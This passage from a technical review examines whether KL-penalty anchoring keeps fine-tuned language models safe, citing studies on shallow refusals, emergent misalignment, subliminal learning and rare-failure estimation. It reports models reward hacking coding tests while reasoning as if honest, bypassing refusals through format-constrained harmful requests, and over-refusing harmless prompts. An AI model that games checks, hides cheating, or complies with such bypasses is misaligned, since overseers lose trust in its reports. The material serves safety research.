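Preference tuning rewards tone, format and caution as well as correct answers, so results on mathematics might not carry over to it. But an earlier comparison suggests that changes are sparse in chat models too. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 queries and checked how the base model ranked each token. The base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens whose rankings changed most largely concerned style and safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", while factual content mostly came from positions where the models agreed. The KL divergence between the models shrank as the response went on.

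In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) let a large base model write and inserted a word from a much smaller chat model whenever the base model's confidence in its next token was low. Confidence was below 50% at only 11% of positions, but these included more than 80% of the positions where the base and chat models' predictions clearly differed.

The inserted words made up roughly 10% of the output. On 11 benchmarks, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model averaged 33.8% alone, and the 7-billion-parameter chat model averaged 42.5%. Together they averaged 57.9%, slightly above the large chat model's 56.7%. Some of this gain probably comes from better use of knowledge the base model already had. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 base model solved only 6.7% of grade-school mathematics problems when asked directly, but 74.6% with words inserted from a 2-billion-parameter chat model, which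 solved 63.8% on its own.

These results make it plausible that much of the change in chat models is also concentrated in a small share of tokens. But they don't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because Llama-2-Chat went through supervised fine-tuning before RLHF, and comparing it with the pretrained model captures both. Lin and colleagues also found similarly low shares of shifted tokens in two chat models that had only supervised fine-tuning. Measuring drift from the anchor would require comparing the final model with the fine-tuned model from which RLHF started.

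### Small weight changes and large output changes

Similar weights, like similar token probabilities, can make a trained model seem closer to its reference than it is. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make the 24-layer GPT-2 medium less toxic. Their data paired ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences with toxic ones, and training converged after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

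DPO barely changed the weights. Every set of parameters in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. Before training, Lee and colleagues had found vectors in the model that raise the probability of toxic words when active. DPO left these vectors almost unchanged. Instead, many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the model's internal state that activated the toxic vectors less. When the researchers made those vectors easier to activate, toxicity returned to 0.458, which showed that the model could still write toxic text.

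Lee and colleagues conjecture that the KL term in preference tuning explains why the changes to the weights were so small and widely spread, but they didn't train a version without the anchor. This explanation is open to doubt because even an explicit KL penalty, which DPO lacks, restricts output probabilities, and a small change in the weights can change these a lot. A low learning rate or a short run could also keep the weights close to their starting values.

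Something other than a KL penalty can also keep weights close to their starting values. The Qwen team's own reinforcement learning recipe had no KL penalty. The team measured the change in weights by dividing the total absolute change by the combined size of the old and new weights. For a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, this ratio was 0.0014 after reinforcement learning and 0.0094 after supervised fine-tuning with the same number of examples and training steps.

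### Safety training and the first few tokens

In a refusal, the decisive tokens usually come first. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The paper also measured the per-token KL between chat models and their base models on harmful answers written by another model. The KL was far higher over the first few tokens than later on, and the paper concluded that safety training uses most of its KL "budget" on those early tokens.

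The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers began its answers with a short refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that help seldom follows a refusal.

This matters for safety because the refusal at the start provides most of the protection. If a response opens without a refusal, its later tokens come from nearly the same distribution as in a model with no safety training.

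Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the responses used in training. Human-written examples rarely start to comply and then refuse. In RLHF, a policy that has learned to open with a refusal rarely starts to comply, so the reward can't correct what it would write after doing so. The KL penalty has the same limitation because it is also averaged over the policy's own responses. It also somewhat favours shallow changes. By the two-outcome bound, eliminating harmful answers from a model that gives them 68.6% of the time requires a KL divergence of at least 1.2 nats per response. A policy stays near that minimum only if it changes little besides the choice between refusing and complying.

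Qi and colleagues measured per-token KL on harmful answers that the chat model would almost never write. Those positions contribute almost nothing to an RLHF penalty, so the KL they plotted isn't the quantity that the penalty limits.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical account that depends less on the training objective. It assumes that a pretrained model tends to continue a response consistently with its first tokens. The paper proves that the gradient is then small at late positions, so training mainly changes the early ones.

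With more recent methods, changes can come later in the response than they do in an ordinary refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a conversation before deciding whether to help. The model's divergence from an unaligned version was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that states the decision, and then faded.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, found a more sustained change in reasoning models. They rewarded models for using their reasoning to identify harmful intent, and for keeping the reasoning and the answer harmless and consistent with each other. The per-token KL from the base model stayed high throughout the response on safety data, but very low on general data. Training included a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001, or 0.01 for the largest model, so a weak anchor is compatible with deep changes in safety behaviour. The penalty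 may have contributed little to the low divergence on general data, because Sun and colleagues also trained on general reasoning problems and removed the part of each safety update that conflicted with them.

That low divergence didn't extend to all harmless requests. In tests with harmless prompts, many of which superficially resemble harmful ones, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% on average. After safety training without such harmless examples, it refused 47.7%, although its average score on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests fell by less than one point. Adding harmless examples to the training data reduced refusals to 22.3%. A token-level comparison covers only the prompts in its sample, so a sample of general prompts could easily miss a change like this.

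## Tests of rare and safety-relevant behaviour under a KL penalty

A few studies add a KL penalty to training known to cause a particular kind of harm, then measure how often the harm still occurs. They test safety more directly than experiments on average quality do, but nearly all of them use supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF or DPO.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on code with hidden security flaws and found that the models then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code. Some answers suggested self-harm, and others expressed racist or sexist views. This effect, in which narrow training leads to broad bad behaviour, is called *emergent misalignment*. It is a demanding test for an anchor because the harm appears on prompts that were not used in training.

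Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five defences on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 5,400 subtly harmful answers from one of four areas: code, law, medicine or security. They then asked the models general questions and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

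One defence added the KL divergence from the original model to the training loss, with a coefficient of 0.1. Each cell below gives the share of misaligned answers, first without a defence and then with this penalty.

| Harmful training data | General questions, 7B | General questions, 32B | Questions on the training topic, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% → 0.4% | 4.2% → 0.0% | 52% → 26% |
| Law | 25.3% → 2.2% | 40.8% → 5.8% | 23% → 9% |
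| Medicine | 19.8% → 1.6% | 35.4% → 2.5% | 52% → 36% |
| Security | 26.3% → 2.0% | 40.8% → 2.9% | 17% → 7% |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment in the smaller model. This result is somewhat optimistic because Kaczér and colleagues chose the coefficient partly for that reduction. They kept the same coefficient for the larger model, which makes it a fairer test, and the penalty removed 86% to 100% of the misalignment there.

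The rate of misaligned answers didn't return to its original level, though. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to general questions 0.08% of the time. After penalized training on legal advice, it did so 2.2% of the time, more than 25 times as often. A tenfold reduction can therefore still leave a behaviour far more common than it was in the reference model.

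Harm on the training topic fell by only 31–62%, so the penalty suppressed broad harm more than the narrow behaviour the data taught. This suggests that the penalty did more than slow all learning equally. But broad misalignment might just take more training to appear, in which case an equal slowdown could also explain the difference.

Two other defences did as well or better. Mixing in 5% ordinary safe examples, chosen because misaligned models gave them especially low probability, reduced broad misalignment by 94% on average and left the narrow behaviour intact. Adding an "evil" direction to the model's internal state during training, so that training would shift the weights less in that direction, reduced broad misalignment by 97%. A third defence, penalizing changes in the internal state, had almost no effect.

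### What the penalty cost on harmless tasks

Kaczér and colleagues also built an algebra task that changes what the arithmetic operators mean. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the three altered versions was 30–38%. With the KL penalty, it stayed at 0–1%, the same as before training. On algebra with the usual meanings, the penalized model scored 48%, compared with 37% after ordinary fine-tuning.

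The coefficient alone doesn't seem to explain this failure. At a position where the original model gives the right token a probability of 1 in 1,000, the loss is lowest when that probability rises to about 97% under a reverse-KL penalty, or 91% under a forward-KL penalty. This assumes that both parts of the loss are averages over the same tokens. So either training stopped far short of the optimum, or the software gave the penalty more weight than the formula implies, for example by summing it over tokens.

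Unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain why the altered algebra was harder, either. On questions in Faroese, which the original model never answered correctly, the penalized model reached 45% accuracy and the ordinarily fine-tuned model reached 42%. Perhaps the algebra was harder because it contradicted answers the model was already confident in. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how much the penalty would hinder real tasks.

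Their one reinforcement learning test used grade-school mathematics and a 3-billion-parameter model. Without a penalty, accuracy rose from 66% to 91%. With a penalty, final accuracy was 88% at $\beta = 0.1$, 78% at 0.3 and 61% at 1.0. Because the test involved no harmful data, it shows how much the anchor reduces accuracy in reinforcement learning but not how well it protects against the effects of such data.

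### Protection on prompts outside the penalty

Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the harmful training examples, not on the general questions, so the improvement on the general questions must have come through the parameters that all prompts share. This is encouraging, because a penalty measured on one set of prompts does not mathematically limit behaviour on others. It also means that the protection depends on how the model generalizes.

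A developer could instead compute the penalty on examples of the behaviour to be preserved. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods that use a limited amount of such alignment data. A simple KL penalty on this data outperformed more sophisticated methods, while just mixing the data into training did not prevent misalignment. Mixing in carefully selected examples has worked in other cases, so the choice of examples probably matters. Azarbal and colleagues still found a consistent trade-off between new capabilities and alignment.

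The protection may also be short-lived. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, found that misalignment spreads again after minimal training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues explain emergent misalignment by arguing that becoming broadly misaligned takes a smaller weight change than becoming misaligned on only one topic, and that the result is more stable. If this explanation is right, a KL penalty can keep a model from becoming broadly misaligned during training without making broad misalignment any harder to reach afterwards.

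Incidental features of the data can affect how lasting such effects look. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect reflected a difference in response length between the good and bad examples. After the researchers equalized the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Experiments that switch a KL penalty on and off would also need to match response lengths.

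### Drift after training on mathematics and code

Training with no harmful examples can change safety behaviour too. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) tuned four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on either mathematics or programming. They measured 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusals, truthfulness, sycophancy and stated preferences for power.

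To test the anchor, researchers added a KL penalty to the supervised fine-tuning of two 3-billion-parameter models and made 112 comparisons with the original models. They counted a behaviour as equivalent if a statistical test indicated that it had changed by no more than 5 percentage points.

| KL coefficient | Average change (percentage points) | Equivalent | Shifted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
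| 0 | 4.68 | 33 | 32 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 30 | 33 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 35 | 27 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 46 | 13 | 53 |

The strongest penalty halved the average change, while the weakest made little difference. A KL term penalizes change whether a model is losing its refusals or becoming more truthful, so the penalty resisted improvements as well as harm. This matters because unpenalized fine-tuning across all four models had moved 28 of 60 measures in the desired direction and 30 in the undesired one.

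RLVR changed the four models by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 5.0 for supervised fine-tuning. Elcock and colleagues describe RLVR as anchored too, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the anchor from the effect of training on the model's own responses.

The 5-point margin suits common behaviours but is much too wide for rare ones. If a failure rose from 1 in 100,000 responses to 1 in 100, its rate would increase by only about one percentage point, and the two rates could still count as equivalent.

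### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A model can also acquire a trait from seemingly unrelated data, which is called *subliminal learning*. For example, if a developer instructs a teacher model to love owls and has it continue sequences of random numbers, a student fine-tuned on those numbers can come to prefer owls, even after the developer has removed every explicit trace of the preference. Harmful traits can be passed on in the same way. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, found that it occurs reliably only if teacher and student start from the same model.

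Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tried to block this with a KL penalty that stayed at full strength for the first of three epochs, then declined steadily to zero. They computed the forward KL on the teacher's responses, so the penalty was never applied to the questions about favourite animals that they used to measure the trait. The table gives averages over five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

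| Change from the original model (percentage points) | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the fading penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the teacher's animal, after number sequences | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Probability of the teacher's animal, after mathematical reasoning | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Accuracy on grade-school mathematics | +23.0 | +22.2 |

Individual results vary widely around the averages. After training on a biased teacher's mathematical reasoning, Gemma 3 4B named the teacher's animal 13.3 points more often with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.1 points more often with the penalty. Llama 3 8B lost 7 points of its gain in mathematics. In another test, students learned from reasoning written in French. The penalty largely kept them answering English questions in English, and they retained much of the gain in accuracy.

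Yanagisawa and colleagues also varied the timing of the penalty. Applying the full penalty only in the first epoch worked about as well as fading it out, and both gave a better trade-off than a constant penalty. Applying it late was worse than keeping it constant. But their measure somewhat favours early penalties because it averages the trait's probability over all of training. A trait that spreads in the first epoch raises that average even if a late penalty then removes it.

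The success of a penalty that fades seems to conflict with the finding that misalignment returns once a penalty ends. Both results could hold if number sequences push a model only weakly towards the trait, while harmful advice pushes it strongly towards misalignment. No experiment has compared the two directly.

A narrower penalty can target the trait itself. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, kept a fixed bank of probe answers and tracked a weighted sum of their log-ratios to the original model, with weights chosen so that the sum rises as the model moves towards the trait. The penalty is zero while the sum stays inside a set band and grows with the square of any excess. In a test with number sequences from a malicious teacher, the penalty cut the student's rate of malicious responses from 29.6% to 6.5%, with little loss of accuracy. Such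 a penalty leaves the rest of the policy free to change, but the developer must know in advance which trait to target.

The same study helps explain why checking individual examples reveals so little. Liu and colleagues scored each example by how much the teacher's instruction raised its probability. This score correlated only weakly, at 0.05 to 0.27, with the example's immediate effect on the student. After 200 training steps, groups of examples with higher scores had produced more drift, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.85. Part of the increase in correlation comes from comparing ten group averages instead of 1,000 noisy single examples, but the increase is also consistent with a signal that builds up gradually.

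### How much carries over to preference tuning

Supervised fine-tuning differs from RLHF in ways that could make the anchor either more or less effective. In the experiments above, the harmful or biased text was already in the training data, and every step pushed the model to imitate it. RLHF reinforces harmful behaviour only if the policy produces it and the reward favours it. But these fine-tuning penalties compared the tuned and reference models' full next-token distributions on fixed text, while RLHF usually penalizes only the tokens that the policy samples. A penalty coefficient of 0.1 also doesn't mean the same thing in the two settings.

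The closest test in reinforcement learning comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained open models on programming problems whose automatic tests could be cheated, for example by exiting the program before the tests could fail. The prompt described the tricks and told the model not to use them.

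Four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters learned to cheat under most of the KL coefficients tried (0, 0.005 and 0.02). In a sweep on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the model learned to cheat faster at lower coefficients. Some of the models also behaved worse on unrelated tests. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model had an average misalignment score of 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% with a coefficient of 0.02. In both cases, it gave misaligned responses 18% of the time on the Frame Colleague test. These runs were among the most misaligned across the four models, so they show that a weak anchor can fail but not how often it does.

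The penalty may even have made the cheating harder to notice. In two pairs of runs, the model trained with the higher coefficient more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly and then cheated. Golechha and colleagues don't claim that the penalty caused this, because they haven't repeated the comparison with more random seeds. If the penalty applies to every token, that could explain the result, because changing a long chain of reasoning would incur a much larger total penalty than a one-line trick would.

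The closest case for DPO involves OLMo 2, whose developers released checkpoints from before and after preference tuning. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri gave the 7-billion-parameter model harmful requests with a harmless formatting instruction attached, such as a limit of 50 words. The model refused these requests before DPO but often complied afterwards. Without the formatting instruction, both versions refused. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

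Xiao and Aranguri traced the change to the preference data, in which some preferred answers complied with harmful requests that the rejected answers refused. They removed 30,000 suspect pairs out of 378,000 and repeated DPO from the same starting checkpoint, which reduced harmful compliance by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead reduced it by 78%. So models trained with the same reference behaved very differently depending on the data. This fits the collapse in refusals that Razin and colleagues found under DPO. But Xiao and Aranguri don't relate the harmful compliance to the size of the divergence.

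Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would compare how often a rare behaviour occurs in several policies trained by RLHF or DPO to the same KL divergence. Such a test is difficult partly because the behaviour is hard to measure.

### Why zero failures is not a rate

In the secret-token example from Reichherzer and colleagues, 2,000 responses typically contain no insecure comparison. Finding none rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 670, at 95% confidence. If one policy failed once in 1,000 responses and another once in 100,000, there would be a 13% chance of seeing no failures in 2,000 responses from each, so the two would look equally safe.

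Published safety evaluations have the same problem. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a scheming study in which one model never showed a certain misbehaviour in 2,800 responses. By the same arithmetic, its true rate could have been as high as 1 in 930. In their own example, they needed a few hundred thousand responses to confirm that fine-tuning on secure code had made the failure rarer.

Their method, ALE (*amplify, locate, estimate*), gets by with far fewer. It starts from the fact that fine-tuning against a failure changes the token probabilities, and that exaggerating the reverse of this change should make the failure common. For each possible next token $u$, the amplified model uses

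$$\log p_a(u) = \log p_{\mathrm{base}}(u) + a\,\big[\log p_{\mathrm{base}}(u) - \log p_{\mathrm{tuned}}(u)\big] - \log Z_a,$$

where $Z_a$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting $a = -1$ gives the fine-tuned model, $a = 0$ the base model, and positive values go beyond it. Suppose a failure depends on one choice between two tokens, and fine-tuning cut its probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. Each step of $a$ then multiplies the odds of failure by five, so at $a = 4$ the model fails about 6% of the time.

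The researchers next choose an amplification strength that produces many failures while the failure rate is still rising steadily, before it levels off near 100%. To find it without labelling any responses, they draw 128 responses at each strength, estimate the KL divergence from the base model, and use the two-outcome formula to convert it into a rough failure rate. In the running example, they chose $a = 4.5$.

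They then label one batch of 1,024 responses at that strength, of which 124 failed in the example. Each failure also carries information about the slope, because its token probabilities show how quickly it would become less likely as $a$ falls. The average over the failures gives the slope $s$ of the log failure rate, and a straight line leads back to the rare rates:

$$\ln P(a) \approx \ln P(4.5) + (a - 4.5)\,s.$$

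For example, if the slope is 1.6, a failure rate of 12% at $a = 4.5$ would imply a rate of about 1 in 55,000 for the fine-tuned model.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, for rates down to a few in 100,000, and 37 were within a factor of three. In one programming task the estimate was about an eighth of the counted rate, so the method could make a model look eight times safer than it is. In another task the estimate was five times too high. A more standard calculation, which reweights the amplified failures to match the original model, was about as accurate in typical cases but sometimes missed by a factor of more than 50. It went wrong when the failures common under amplification weren't the ones the original model produces.

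Two related methods reduce sampling by similar amounts. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend the model with a less safe variant and extrapolate in much the same way. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports estimates of harmful-output rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, also obtained with deliberately unsafe versions of the model.

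### Failure rates plotted against KL

ALE's amplified models also provide rare evidence of how a failure rate changes with divergence. Reichherzer and colleagues took six fine-tuned checkpoints of one model, three trained to write the secure comparison and three trained to write the insecure one, and amplified each in the direction that makes the failure more common. The six failure curves differed greatly when plotted against the strength $a$, because the same increase in $a$ changes some checkpoints more than others, but they roughly lined up over four orders of magnitude when plotted against KL divergence from the base model.

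This result doesn't make KL a general measure of safety. The researchers chose all six directions because they change the rate of this one failure, so that failure accounted for much of the divergence. The six also shared a base model, a prompt and a starting failure rate, and under those conditions the two-outcome formula predicts similar curves. Ordinary preference tuning also changes tone, length and content, so two policies with the same KL could have very different failure rates.

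ALE would suit an anchored policy because the developer has both the policy and its reference and can read the token probabilities of each. But the evidence so far comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, a few fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

### Failures that appear as use grows

ALE estimates how often a given prompt leads to a failure. A deployed model receives far more prompts than any test contains, and some are much more dangerous than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study how the risk from the worst prompt grows with the number of prompts.

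For each prompt, they measure the probability that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. They find that it tends to follow

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

with constants $C$ and $k$ that they fit to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. Suppose one prompt in 100 produces the behaviour at least once in a million responses, and one in 1,000 at least once in 10,000. Then $-\ln Q$ falls by a third for every tenfold increase in $n$. Among 100,000 prompts, the worst should produce the behaviour in about 1.7% of responses, although a test with 1,000 prompts and one response to each would almost certainly have found nothing.

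Jones and colleagues used tests with 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the result for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models and their base versions on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. The study didn't vary a KL penalty, but the rare prompts that dominate its forecasts barely affect an average KL divergence.

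The forecasts assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, found that the method usually overestimates risk, which is the safer direction of error. That bias can disappear if the test set misses a rare kind of prompt on which the model fails often. The harmful requests with a word limit that Goodfire tried on OLMo 2 could be prompts of this kind. A test set of only plain harmful requests would contain none of them, and extrapolating from its results would not reveal the problem.
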